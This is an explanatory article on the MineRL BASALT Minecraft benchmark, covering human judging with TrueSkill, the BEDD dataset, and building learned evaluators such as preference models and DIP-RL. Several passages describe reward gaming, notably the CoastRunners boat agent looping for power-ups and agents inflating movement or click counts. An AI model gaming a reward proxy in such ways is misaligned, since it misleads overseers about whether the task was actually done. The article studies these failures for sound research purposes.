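# Replacing human evaluators with learned metrics in open-ended agent benchmarks

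## Agent benchmarks scored by human judges

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing artificial agents, which are programs that act step by step in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot body. In most benchmarks, another program scores the agents by adding up points or checking whether they reached a goal. For some tasks, such as "Build a beautiful waterfall and photograph it", nobody knows how to write that program. Benchmarks made of such tasks have to rely on human judges, who watch recordings of the agents and decide which did better. Human judging is slow and costly, so researchers have begun to build learned evaluators, models that score or compare the recordings instead. Whether such a model can adequately replace the judges depends on why the benchmark needed them.

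### Reward functions and what they leave out

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, a designer writes a reward function, which is a program that scores the agent's behaviour. Training then changes the agent over many attempts to raise the score. The score is a measurable proxy for designer intent, which is what the people who set the task want done, including what they did not or could not write down. An agent can therefore score well without doing what they want.

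*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) introduces the problem with a well-known case from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards bonus points for collecting power-ups. An agent trained to maximise the score learned to loop forever collecting them, which earned it a far higher score without ever finishing the race. The training had not malfunctioned. The score is a tolerable proxy for racing well when humans play, because they assume they are meant to finish, but it is a poor one for an agent that learns only from the score.

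Shah and colleagues attribute such failures to the learner treating the reward function as the "single source of truth" about the best behaviour in every possible situation, including those the designer never imagined. They prefer to treat it as one piece of evidence about what the designer wants, possibly flawed or incomplete, and to combine it with other evidence. A person can record a demonstration of the task or say which of two attempts was better. These techniques are called learning from human feedback. The way they were tested was awkward, because researchers mostly used benchmarks that did have a reward function, which they hid from the learner and used only for grading at the end.

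### BASALT and its two design criteria

MineRL BASALT (the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) was an attempt to do without that hidden reward function. Researchers at UC Berkeley led the first round, a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. A second round followed in 2022. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* (2022) announced that round and a new version of the simulator, in which agents see and act much as a human player does. Both rounds used Minecraft, a game in which players explore, dig and build in a world made of blocks. Entrants received a short English description of each task, a software environment to run agents in, and human demonstrations.

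In his *Alignment Newsletter*, the lead organiser, Rohin Shah, set out two criteria for the tasks. A reward function for them should be hard to write, and an agent should be able to pursue many other goals in the same world.

The difficulty of writing a reward function for the waterfall task illustrates the first criterion. Rewarding the agent for emptying its water bucket also rewards a puddle on flat ground, and rewarding it for a waterfall in the final image also rewards a photograph of an existing natural waterfall. Neither reward function measures beauty. The organisers' own baseline agent, which imitated human players, behaved much like the second example, in that it learned to walk up to waterfalls but typically did not create any.

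Entrants were still allowed to write reward functions by hand. In the forum discussion of the announcement post, *BASALT*, Shah explained that if reward functions are hard to specify, it should be possible to set tasks where people fail to write them even when allowed to. The rules did forbid extracting information from inside the Minecraft simulator, such as the distance to the nearest tree, because no one can read the state of the physical world directly. An unconvinced commenter could imagine solving the waterfall task without machine learning, given a massive amount of work. Shah conceded that hand-written rules of thumb worried him more than hand-written rewards, but predicted that such rules would not be enough either.

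Hand-written rules helped teams beat other entrants but did not solve the tasks. KAIROS, the winning team of 2021, hand-engineered several subtasks and chained them with learned ones. GoUp, the 2022 winner, built its houses with hard-coded sequences of actions. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), who turned the competition into a standing benchmark in *BEDD*, report that after two years no agent had matched human players.

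These victories also exposed a limit of human judging. The organisers wanted to encourage learning from human feedback, but judges comparing two videos could only assess whether the agents did what the task descriptions asked, not how the teams had made them. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a retrospective on the 2022 round, discusses this tension. That year KAIROS returned with a method that learned from human preferences. It scored poorly but received a separate research prize for following the intent of the competition.

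The second criterion, that the world should allow many goals, addresses a weakness in older benchmarks. In many Atari games, an agent that does the wrong thing gets stuck or dies, so avoiding failure already leads it toward what the designer wanted. Shah and colleagues point out that agents driven purely by curiosity, with no reward signal, tend to score well in these games. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a learner that received the same reward at every step still reached about a third of expert performance, because staying upright correlates with the official reward. A method could therefore appear to have learned a person's goal when it had only learned not to fall over. This is much less of a problem in Minecraft, where an agent can survive indefinitely without doing a requested task such as pouring a bucket of water.

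### The four tasks

The tasks were named FindCave, MakeWaterfall, CreateVillageAnimalPen and BuildVillageHouse in both years. The details below follow the 2022 instructions, which Milani and colleagues reprint word for word.

In FindCave, the agent starts on a plain and has three minutes to look for a cave. It may not dig down from the surface to make one, and it must end the episode once it is inside. The organisers meant this to be the easiest of the four tasks.

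MakeWaterfall puts the agent in the mountains with a water bucket, some cobblestone, a pickaxe and a shovel. It must build a beautiful waterfall and then move to a spot from which to take a scenic picture of it, all within five minutes. Minecraft has no camera, so the view at the moment the agent ends the episode counts as the photograph. (In 2021 the agent did this by throwing a snowball; in 2022 it pressed the escape key.)

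In CreateVillageAnimalPen, the agent starts in or near a village with fences, gates and food for luring animals. It has five minutes to build a pen next to one of the houses. The pen should hold at least two animals of one kind and none of any other, and players should be able to get in and out easily through a gate. The agent must not harm the village, for example by taking animals out of existing pens, damaging houses or farms, or attacking villagers.

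BuildVillageHouse allows twelve minutes, and the organisers expected it to be the hardest task. The agent must build a new house in the style of the village, in an appropriate place and without doing any harm, and then turn around slowly to show the walls and roof. The house doesn't have to copy a neighbouring one exactly, and the organisers were more interested in slight deviations that keep the style. People can understand this criterion easily enough, but it is very hard to express as a formula.

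Parts of these descriptions look like a checklist. For example, a program with access to the game's internal state could presumably count the cows in a pen. "Appropriate", "scenic" and "harm" would be harder to check automatically, because the examples in the instructions don't cover every case.

### From two videos to a rating

Scoring begins after teams have submitted one trained agent for each task. The organisers run each agent in new test worlds, producing a set of videos for each agent. Minecraft generates both the training and test worlds from numbers called seeds, but the test worlds use different seeds.

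A human judge then reads the task description and watches two videos, each showing a different agent in the same test world. The judge decides which agent did the task better, or calls a draw. Using the same world prevents differences in terrain from affecting the comparison, since a cave may be nearby in one world and far away in another. The 2021 plan also had judges look at calibration examples first, to give them a sense of what good and bad attempts look like.

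Each answer is a pairwise comparison. BASALT turns thousands of these comparisons into a ranking with TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft built to match players on Xbox Live. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel present it in *TrueSkill* as a generalisation of the Elo ratings used in chess. Instead of Elo's single number, TrueSkill gives each player a mean μ, which is the current best estimate of the player's skill, and a standard deviation σ, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. The model assumes that a player's performance in any one match varies around their skill with a fixed noise β. It also assumes that the better performance wins, unless the two are closer than a set margin, in which case the match is a draw.

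After each match the system revises both players' numbers with Bayes' rule. For two players and no draws, the update is:

μ(winner) rises by (σ²/c) · V(t)

μ(loser) falls by (σ²/c) · V(t)

σ² of each player shrinks by the factor 1 − (σ²/c²) · W(t)

In each line, σ is that player's deviation. c² = 2β² + σ²(winner) + σ²(loser) combines all the uncertainty in the match, and t is the winner's lead in mean before the match, divided by c. V(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t divided by the area under it to the left of t, and W(t) = V(t) · (V(t) + t). Both are large when the result is a surprise and close to zero when it was almost certain beforehand.

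Two new agents start with the standard values, μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, and the usual performance noise, β = 4.17. Then c² = 2 × 17.4 + 69.4 + 69.4, or about 173.6, and c is about 13.2. Because their means are equal, t = 0, V = 0.798 and W = 0.637. One win shifts each mean by 69.4 / 13.2 × 0.798, or about 4.2, so the winner moves to about 29.2 and the loser to about 20.8. Each agent's variance falls from 69.4 to about 51.8, so its standard deviation falls to about 7.19.

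If the two agents meet again, a second win for the favourite moves each mean by only about 1.8 points, while an upset moves each by about 5.7 and puts the former loser ahead. According to the documentation for one TrueSkill software package, a lead of one β, here 4.17 points, corresponds to about a 76% chance of winning.

TrueSkill uses only the result of a match, not the margin of victory. Microsoft Research explains that a player who beats the others by a factor of ten gets no more credit than one who wins by a single point. In BASALT, a judge's choice of an excellent waterfall over an agent stuck in a hole therefore counts the same as a slight preference between two decent waterfalls. The size of the difference affects the ratings only indirectly, over many matches against many opponents.

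The number of matches needed to rank agents depends on how evenly matched and how erratic they are. For two-player contests, Microsoft Research gives a minimum of about twelve games per player, and up to three times that under less favourable conditions. The BASALT organisers planned to choose the most informative pairs, generally those whose result is hard to predict. They still needed thousands of comparisons in 2021 before the ranking stabilised, according to *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022).

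Agents receive separate ratings on each task, which are then combined into a final score. The organisers originally planned to subtract the task's average rating from each agent's rating, divide by the standard deviation across agents, and average the results over the four tasks, so that no single task would dominate. But when all agents behave alike on a task, this method magnifies small differences in their ratings, which may be noise and can decide the competition. For example, if the standard deviation is only 0.1, an agent rated 0.2 above the average receives a score of 2. The organisers therefore never divided by less than 1, which reduces the score in this example to 0.2. In 2022 they kept this rule and described the final score as a sum over tasks instead of an average, which gives the same ranking.

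### An "unavoidable evil"

In their 2021 proposal, Shah and the other organisers call the difficulties of human judging an "unavoidable evil". They argue that any other metric would probably need some sort of formal specification, and they had picked the tasks because these lacked one. They list four problems with human judging.

The organisers list replicability first. Different people will not give exactly the same verdicts on the same videos, so nobody can rerun the evaluation and get identical scores. The organisers hoped for the weaker property of reproducibility, meaning that a second evaluation would give similar results.

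Judges may also be biased, overlooking things that matter or giving weight to things that do not. The proposal gives this little attention, on the ground that entrants should optimise for the judges' ratings, whatever the organisers care about. That is a fair rule for a contest, but it makes the ratings a measurable proxy for what the designers intend. A game score is also a proxy, though a much less informed one. The proposal acknowledges that in real applications someone would have to ensure that the judges' ratings track real-world value.

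Human verdicts can also be hard to interpret. A team with a low score may not know what went wrong, so judges also answer questions about specific features of the agents' behaviour. This helps only in part, since a judge may be reacting to something that no question covers. Individual judgements are also noisy, and compensating for the noise requires collecting many of them. The proposal put the cost at about $100 per submission, too much to pay throughout the competition.

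The top three teams in the 2021 contest were so close that Shah and colleagues thought a second evaluation might plausibly have ranked them differently. The ratings are also meaningful only within the group of agents being compared, so scores from different years can't easily be compared. Because paid judging had to wait until the end, entrants relied until then on a public leaderboard, where site visitors and other competitors supplied the comparisons. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, offered a lottery to attract volunteers, but too few comparisons came in, and the final ranking did not resemble the public one. Entrants had spent months without a reliable way to tell whether a change had improved their agent, which is perhaps the most practical argument for an automatic evaluator.

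For the final ranking of 2021, the organisers hired a small pool of contractors; the retrospective thanks eight people for supplying the comparisons. In 2022 they moved to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do short online tasks for pay, and got usable answers from 65 workers, the most active of whom contributed about a tenth of the total. Because the organisers didn't know these workers, they needed more formal quality control. Workers had to have more than 10,000 accepted tasks on the platform and an acceptance rate above 99%, pass a questionnaire on basic Minecraft knowledge, and justify each choice in writing. Milani and colleagues read these justifications to find duplicated or irrelevant text, discarded 417 answers as a result, and recommend the practice for similar evaluations.

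In the 2022 round, two human players and an agent that acted at random also did the tasks in the same ten test worlds as the entrants. The judges compared recordings of these runs with the others in the usual way, which gave the otherwise purely relative ratings an approximate floor and ceiling.

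## What the released BASALT data contains

In December 2023 the BASALT organisers published data from their competition as the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset (BEDD), partly so that other researchers could try to automate the judging. It has two main parts. The demonstrations are recordings of people doing the four tasks, with every key press and mouse movement. The judgements are the answers that human judges gave in the 2022 round, together with the videos they compared. An evaluator could learn from the demonstrations, which show mostly competent attempts, or from the judgements, which show how people rank better and worse ones.

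The table gives the size of both parts. Most of the figures come from Milani et al.'s dataset paper, and the figures for draws come from Milani et al.'s 2022 retrospective.

| Task | Demonstrations | Hours of play | Average length | Ended by the player | Comparisons | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 5,466 | 91 | 60 s | 93% | 722 | 28% |
| MakeWaterfall | 4,176 | 97 | 84 s | 98% | 682 | 31% |
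| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2,708 | 89 | 119 s | 95% | 914 | 44% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 778 | 85 | 391 s | 92% | 731 | 44% |
| All tasks | 13,128 | 361 | 99 s | 95% | 3,049 | 37% |

### The demonstrations

Twenty contractors recorded most of the demonstrations between April and July 2022, for $20 an hour, and three of the organisers added some of their own. The recordings have 20 frames per second, and each frame comes with the player's keyboard and mouse input at that moment. At that rate, 361 hours amount to the 26 million image-action pairs that Milani and colleagues report. (Their earlier retrospective mentioned more than 600 hours, which does not fit this count.)

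The recording software cut long sessions into five-minute files, so the 13,128 attempts fill 13,928 videos. This matters most for BuildVillageHouse, where 778 attempts fill 1,399 files. If a model treated each file as a complete attempt, its input would often show a half-built house, or a tour of a house with no record of how the player built it. The organisers used a simple rule to match files from the same attempt and published the resulting list of complete attempts. They checked the rule manually and found that it was wrong less than 1% of the time.

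The dataset paper describes 95% of the attempts as successes, but nobody checked the results. An attempt counts as a success if the player ended the episode, and as a failure if the player died or ran out of time. Both labels can be wrong. One player ended a FindCave episode in under two seconds, probably by a misclick, and the attempt still counts as a success. In 67 other FindCave attempts, the player found a cave but went looking for more instead of ending the episode. If all 67 are labeled failures, they make up about a sixth of the failures on that task.

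The organisers found these oddities by sorting the recordings on various measures and looking at the extremes. They estimate that such cases make up less than 1% of the dataset. This method is good at catching attempts that are unusually short or long, but it would probably miss an ugly waterfall or a house in the wrong style, because those attempts can be of ordinary length. The success label is therefore weak evidence of the qualities that made the tasks hard to score.

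A larger limitation for training an evaluator is that the demonstrations contain few bad attempts. Only about 650 ended in death or a timeout, and in some of those the player had completed the task. A model trained on thousands of decent waterfalls and hardly any poor ones has little basis for telling them apart.

A developer could fill this gap by using videos of weak agents as the bad examples, but a model might then learn to recognise how a video was recorded instead of how the player behaved. About 88% of the demonstration videos use one variant of H.264, and most of the others use a second. Their bitrates also vary. Milani and colleagues say that people cannot see these differences but that training algorithms might detect them. The demonstrators also played in a modified copy of Minecraft that recorded their input, whereas the agents ran in the MineRL simulator. If the two programs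 leave different traces in the image, a model could use those traces, rather than the waterfall, to separate good attempts from bad ones.

### The judgements

The judgements cover 17 agents: the top 13 entries in the 2022 competition, the organisers' baseline, a random agent and two human players, both Minecraft experts who co-wrote the dataset paper.

The 65 crowdworkers spent about 273 hours on the 3,049 valid comparisons. The organisers had expected each comparison to take 15 minutes and paid $3.75 for it, but the workers took about five minutes on average. Collecting the data cost $14,849 in total, or about $4.87 per valid comparison.

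This count excludes the 417 discarded answers, about 12% of those submitted. But the organisers published all the answers, along with a list of the workers whose answers they considered unreliable. Anyone who trains on the file without removing those workers' answers will include data from people who, for example, gave the same answer to every task.

The data contains 27,905 answers, or about nine per comparison, including those to questions about particular aspects of the two attempts. The MakeWaterfall form covered the following points.

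| What the judge had to decide | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Whether each player created a waterfall | Left, right or both |
| Whether each player's video ended on a view of a waterfall that the player had built | Left, right or both |
| Who moved more efficiently | Left, right, draw or not applicable |
| Who chose a better location | The same; draw if neither made a waterfall |
| Who took a better picture | The same; draw if neither photographed a waterfall of their own |
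| Who seemed more like a human than a bot | Left, right, draw or not applicable |
| Who was better overall | Left, right or draw |
| Why | At least 100 characters of text |

The first two questions ask about each video on its own, so their answers can serve as success labels, unlike the pairwise verdicts. The mix of questions differs in the other tasks. CreateVillageAnimalPen has six questions about individual videos, including whether animals could escape from the pen and whether it held at least two of the same type. BuildVillageHouse has only one, about harm to the village. Its other questions about the house are comparative, such as whose building better matched the local style and whose looked better.

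The separate answers could help keep an evaluator from reducing a task to its easiest part. Milani and colleagues found that GoUp, the winning entry, created waterfalls at a rate fairly close to the human players' but did worse on every other question, including location and picture. A label that recorded only whether a waterfall existed would not have shown this difference. An agent that does very little can still score well on the question about harm, because it also does little damage. Milani and colleagues recommend checking that the random agent scores poorly on every question except that one.

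The written explanations add another 114,070 words, or about 37 per comparison. They often give the reason for a verdict more precisely than the fixed questions do. One MakeWaterfall judge compared a player who failed to climb a mountainside with one who "didn't finish the tasks" but could at least navigate, and preferred the second. That player may never have made a waterfall, but the verdict alone would count as a win at making waterfalls.

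The tone of a judge's explanation is a poor guide to the quality of the attempt. An automatic sentiment analysis sorted the explanations into positive, neutral and negative, and 63% of them were positive even when one of the two players was the random agent. The results for the random agent, the baseline, UniTeam (the runner-up) and GoUp did not differ significantly from one another. The paper suggests that the judges were being kind because they knew the players were competing. Judges may also tend to praise the winner when they explain a choice, however bad both attempts were.

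### How reliable the verdicts are

The judges knew Minecraft but were not necessarily experts. They had to score 65% on a qualifying quiz, and the instructions asked for at least five hours of experience with the game. About ten workers gave more than 100 answers each, and together they supplied at least a third of the data. An evaluator trained on these verdicts would learn the preferences of a fairly small group, although the retrospective describes the spread of answers as a healthy diversity. The organisers deliberately collected no demographic information about the judges.

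The judges may also have missed parts of the longer videos. A BuildVillageHouse attempt can last twelve minutes, but the average comparison on that task took a little over six minutes, including the time to fill in the form. Unless most agents stopped early, many judges must have skipped ahead or sped up the playback. A model trained on such a verdict receives the whole video, with no indication of which parts the judge based it on.

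The MakeWaterfall form also contained an error. It still gave the 2021 rule that players take the picture by throwing a snowball, although the 2022 agents had no snowballs in their starting equipment. Most judges could presumably work out what had happened, since one question was about what the player was looking at when the video ended. But a judge who took the description literally could have marked down an agent for following its instructions.

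### Draws and close matches

Over a third of the verdicts, 1,135 of 3,049, are draws. That leaves 1,914 comparisons with a winner, or between 411 and 521 per task. Judges declared draws most often on the two building tasks, which the retrospective takes to mean that the agents were harder to tell apart there. The organisers collected extra comparisons on those tasks to compensate.

The share of draws was much higher in 2021, at 80%. Milani and colleagues point out that the agents had improved by 2022, which would make differences easier to see. They also acknowledge that the switch from contractors to Mechanical Turk workers may have caused the drop. Because both the agents and the judges changed, we can't tell from these figures which mattered more.

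Draws are ambiguous as training labels. Two players may have built equally beautiful waterfalls, or neither may have built one. For the questions about location and picture, the form told judges to choose a draw if neither player had built one. A model that learns only that the two videos are equal will treat a pair of failures like a pair of successes. For tasks with questions about each player's achievements, the answers can separate the two cases. On BuildVillageHouse, the only such question is about harm, so a developer would have to rely on the written explanations.

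The evaluation server picked the most informative pairs to compare, which also affects what a model can learn from the data. This method ranks agents efficiently but favours close contests, so the comparisons are probably harder, and the verdicts noisier, than in a random sample. An evaluator's agreement rate on this data would tend to understate how well it distinguishes agents of clearly different quality.

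### A small number of videos

For this purpose, the dataset is smaller than its number of comparisons suggests. The retrospective reports ten test worlds per task, while the dataset paper lists eleven. With one video per agent and world, 17 agents give only 170 or 187 different videos per task, and each video appears in eight or nine comparisons on average. The 17 agents form 136 possible pairs, so each pair was compared about 5.6 times per task.

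This makes it harder to test an evaluator on data it has not seen. BEDD has no recommended train/test split. If a developer splits the comparisons at random, most test videos will also appear in the training data, and the evaluator could do well by memorizing which videos usually win. Holding out some worlds avoids this, but still tests the evaluator on agents that appear in its training data.

The most demanding test would hold out whole agents, since the point of an evaluator is to score new ones. If a developer holds out four of the 17, only six of the 136 pairs consist of two held-out agents. At 5.6 comparisons per pair, that is about 34 comparisons per task, and more than a third of them are likely to be draws. Comparisons between a held-out agent and one of the other 13 would add to the total, but the second agent would already be in the training data.

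A test score also needs a noise ceiling, the rate at which human judges agree with one another. If two people agree on only 75% of pairs, an evaluator that agrees with one of them 72% of the time does nearly as well as a person could. The dataset paper does not report a noise ceiling. A researcher could estimate one if different judges had compared the same two videos, which seems to have happened fairly often. With ten worlds, there are 1,360 possible pairs of videos per task, and judges made between 682 and 914 comparisons. If the server had chosen pairs at random, about 700 of the 3,049 comparisons would have repeated an earlier pair.

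The actual number could well be higher, because the server favoured certain pairs of agents. But repeats are only useful here if they come from different workers, and they would mostly involve closely matched agents, on which people are more likely to disagree. A ceiling estimated from these repeats would be too low for easier comparisons. The questions about each player provide another estimate. The average video appears in eight or nine comparisons, so several judges should have answered whether the player creates a waterfall, each after seeing the video alongside a different opponent.

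### The gap between agents and people

The 2022 leaderboard shows another limit on what an evaluator can learn. The table below gives normalised TrueSkill ratings, where zero is the average for each task, and leaves out most of the lower-ranked teams.

| Task | Human 2 | Human 1 | GoUp | UniTeam | voggite | Baseline | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.43 | −1.80 |
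| MakeWaterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.23 | −1.29 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −1.14 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.42 | −1.16 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.32 | −1.35 |

On average, the best agent scores closer to the baseline than to the weaker of the two human players. The gap between agent and human is narrowest for MakeWaterfall and widest for CreateVillageAnimalPen, where GoUp scores 0.28 and the lower human score is 2.46. These scores are averages over several worlds, so an individual GoUp video may well be much better than the average. But no agent in the dataset consistently performs between the level of the best entries and that of the experts. Agents that improve on the 2022 entries will pass through this range, and an evaluator would have few examples to learn from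 when ranking them.

Below the gap, the differences between agents were rather basic. Milani and colleagues report that all the 2022 entries could move around the world and differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. A model could therefore predict many of the verdicts from signs of purposeful activity, without learning anything about beauty or architectural style.

Comparisons between agents and people allow a different shortcut. A human player is involved in 31 of the 136 possible pairs, and the ratings imply that the human nearly always beats the agent. A model that only recognised how people move the camera would get most of these verdicts right. It would also underrate a future agent that built an excellent house in an obviously mechanical way, and overrate one that moved like a person but built nothing. A developer could check for this by looking at comparisons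 where the judges said the losing player seemed more human.

### Counting clicks and key presses

The dataset paper also uses the demonstrations to examine some much simpler measures of progress. One is the length of an attempt. People took about a minute to find a cave and six and a half minutes to build a house, so an agent that stops after twenty seconds has probably not built a house. Another is the number of right-clicks, which roughly tracks how many blocks the player placed. It is around 180 for BuildVillageHouse and between 20 and 40 for MakeWaterfall and CreateVillageAnimalPen. The third is the number of steps during which the player held down a movement key, which roughly tracks distance.

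These counts are easy to compute and can expose an agent that is doing nothing. An agent that never moves is unlikely to find a cave, and one that never places a block can't build a pen. But the counts describe even human play only crudely. The right mouse button places blocks, but it also empties buckets and opens gates, so the number of right-clicks is not quite the number of blocks placed.

Milani and colleagues suggest monitoring the counts during training but warn against optimising them directly, because agents can easily exploit them. For example, an agent could raise its movement count by walking into a wall for three minutes, or its click count by scattering blocks across a field. A learned evaluator should be harder to exploit because it can use the whole video. But it is also a proxy, and if it has learned to reward signs of purposeful activity, it may have similar weaknesses that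 are more difficult to spot.

The benchmark includes a fifth task, ObtainDiamondShovel, to help researchers test methods for learning a reward. It has an ordinary reward function, which gives points for each new item on the way to crafting the shovel. A researcher can train a reward model without using those points, then compare the model's scores with the points. The comparison is exact and takes little effort, but it covers only the kind of task that a program can already score.

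### Use of the judgements since 2023

The organisers hoped that others would use the judgements to develop automatic evaluators that would help during development but not replace people. As of October 2026, no published work appears to have trained an evaluator on them. Two teams in the 2022 competition, KAIROS and KABasalt, built reward models from human preferences, but they could not have used this data, which the organisers collected only when judging the entries.

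Later researchers have mostly used other parts of BASALT. *ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) tests whether vision-language models, which take in both images and text, can follow what happens in a video by asking them to match videos with written descriptions. Only 53 of its more than 4,000 videos are from Minecraft. Some of those come from BASALT, but the test does not use the BASALT judges' verdicts. *PLAICraft* (2025), which introduces another set of Minecraft recordings, cites BEDD as earlier work on evaluation.

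The demonstrations have been more useful to people building agents. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe Mirror, an agent that generates a short video of what should happen next and works out which keys to press to make it happen. They trained the video generator on a large collection of Minecraft recordings and then on the BASALT demonstrations for each task. Mirror learned the controls by practising in the game, without records of human players' key presses. After five hours of play, it had the highest success rates on FindCave and MakeWaterfall in a comparison that included GoUp, UniTeam and KAIROS.

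Ryu and colleagues believe that Mirror is the first agent to succeed at MakeWaterfall through learned behaviour alone, without hard-coded actions or separately trained classifiers. If they are right, the successful waterfalls in the 2022 judgements came from human players or from agents that used such aids. An evaluator trained on those judgements would have no examples of a fully learned agent succeeding at the task, although the competition was meant to encourage such agents.

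## How an evaluator is built from demonstrations and judgements

An evaluator for a task such as MakeWaterfall takes a video of an attempt and returns a score or a yes-or-no answer, or takes two videos and chooses between them. Methods for building one differ mainly in what people must supply and what the model learns from it. No published evaluator appears to use the BASALT judgements, so the evidence on these methods comes from other Minecraft projects, a simulated household, a robot arm and a commercial video game.

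| Method | What people supply | What the model learns to do | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | Verdicts on pairs of videos | Give the preferred video the higher score | A score with no fixed zero | Works only on videos like those in the training data |
| Evaluator from demonstrations | Recordings of people doing the task | Tell the demonstrations from other behaviour | A score or probability | Measures resemblance to the demonstrators |
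| Video-text similarity | Narrated videos from the internet | Match each clip with its own narration | The similarity between a clip and the task description | Responds to what is in view, not to what the agent did |
| Prompted vision-language model | A task description, sometimes with criteria | Nothing new | Scores with reasons | Misses small or brief details |
| Fine-tuned vision-language model | Success labels for many videos | Answer as the labellers did | Yes or no | Loses accuracy on new tasks |

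### Preference models

A preference model is the most direct use of BASALT's pairwise comparisons. A video encoder turns the frames into a long list of numbers that summarises what they show, and a small network reduces that list to a single score. A developer would not have to train the encoder from scratch, because the evaluator could use the internal representations of Video PreTraining (VPT), a large model already trained on Minecraft videos. Milani and colleagues released code that trains agents on these representations.

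The judges chose between videos and never gave scores, so training needs a formula that turns two scores into a predicted verdict. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two videos, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Suppose the model gives one waterfall video a score of 1.2 and another 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the formula gives the higher-scored video a 0.69 probability of winning. Training adjusts the network to lower the total loss over all the comparisons. If the judge preferred the higher-scored video, this comparison adds −ln 0.69, or 0.37, to the loss. If the judge preferred the other one, it adds −ln 0.31, or 1.17. An unexpected verdict causes a larger adjustment than an expected one.

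TrueSkill also changes its ratings more after unexpected results, but it only keeps a rating for each agent. A preference model computes its score from the images, so a verdict on one video also changes the scores of similar-looking videos. The model can therefore score an agent that no judge has seen.

The Bradley-Terry formula has no room for draws, which make up more than a third of the BASALT verdicts. A developer could discard them, but would lose the information that the judge saw no clear difference. An extension that the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970 adds the draw as a third outcome. It gives each outcome a weight:

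A wins: exp(s(A))

Draw: ν · exp((s(A) + s(B)) / 2)

B wins: exp(s(B))

The probability of an outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three. The constant ν reflects how readily judges call a draw. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4 and ν = 1, the weights are 3.32, 2.23 and 1.49. The first video therefore has a probability of about 0.47 of winning, 0.32 of drawing and 0.21 of losing. As in the simpler model, it is about 2.2 times as likely to win as to lose. If the judge calls a draw, training moves the two scores closer together.

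The developer can estimate ν from the data along with the rest of the model, but the estimate may not hold for other judges or agents. The probability of a draw is ν / (2 + ν) when two videos are equally good, and lower when they are not. In 2022, judges declared draws in 44% of comparisons on BASALT's two building tasks, which would require a ν of at least 1.6. The 80% draw rate in 2021 would require a ν of at least 8.

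Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the result of either formula. Training therefore determines only the differences between scores, and no particular score marks the point at which a waterfall exists. BASALT's yes-or-no questions about each player could supply that reference point. For example, a developer could add a second output to the network and train it to predict whether the judges saw a waterfall.

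The main weakness of preference models is that they tend to be narrow. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) observe in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* that such models are often accurate only for the tasks and conditions in their training data, and that extending them takes a lot of extra labelling. The BASALT judgements cover fewer than 200 videos per task, so a model trained on them would probably have this problem.

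### Learning from demonstrations alone

BASALT has far more demonstrations than judged videos, which makes the demonstrations attractive as training data for an evaluator. Few of them are bad, so the developer also needs worse attempts. These are easiest to get from the agent in training, whose early attempts are usually poor.

One option is a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell demonstrations from the agent's attempts. It outputs the probability that a video shows a demonstrator, which developers can use as a score. In adversarial imitation learning, the agent trains to raise that probability while the discriminator keeps learning from the agent's latest attempts.

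Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues (2023), in *DIP-RL*, turn the same contrast into pairwise comparisons. Their method, Demonstration-Inferred Preference Reinforcement Learning, grew out of their entry in the 2022 BASALT competition. It works as follows:

1. The program takes a short segment from a demonstration and another from the agent's own play.
2. It records the demonstration as the preferred segment, without asking a person.
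3. A reward model gives a score to every step, adds up the scores in each segment and learns from the totals through the Bradley-Terry loss.
4. The agent trains on the reward model's scores and produces new segments for comparison.

The stated reason for combining demonstrations with judgements is that the first comparisons in ordinary preference learning are of little use. An untrained agent produces only bad behaviour, and a judge's comparison of two bad clips provides little information about what a good one looks like. A demonstration provides a good example from the start.

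The step-by-step scores suit an agent in training, which needs feedback along the way, but adding them up would make whole attempts of different lengths hard to compare fairly. A BuildVillageHouse attempt can last 14,400 steps, so an average score of only 0.001 per step would add up to 14.4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that attempt would be almost certain to beat one with a total of zero. The length of the video could therefore affect the result more than the quality of the house.

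Novoseller and colleagues tested DIP-RL on chopping trees because the environment counts the logs, which makes the result easy to measure. They collected 25 demonstrations, always started the agent in the same place and ended the task at four logs. They also reduced the agent's button combinations from 8,641 to 24. In its best episode, the DIP-RL agent collected all four logs, as the human players always did. Averaged over all of training, it collected about two and a half times as many logs as an agent that received the actual log count as its reward.

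This is weaker evidence for the learned evaluator than it may seem, because DIP-RL also mixed demonstrations into the agent's training data, and the comparison agent had none. Soft Q Imitation Learning (SQIL) also trained on demonstrations but used no learned evaluator. It gave every demonstration step a reward of 1 and every step of the agent's own play a reward of 0, and it collected 14% more logs per episode than DIP-RL. The paper does not compare the learned scores with the log count, so it does not show how well the evaluator recognised success. The team NotYourRL introduced the rule of always preferring the demonstration in the 2021 BASALT competition, and found that the learned reward did not significantly improve its agent.

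All these methods may measure how closely an agent resembles the demonstrator instead of whether it succeeds, because the label depends only on who produced the video. If an agent builds a better waterfall than the demonstrator did, its video still counts as the worse one. Recognising how people move the camera is a shortcut that gives most of the right answers in BASALT's comparisons between people and agents, and it could give all of them here.

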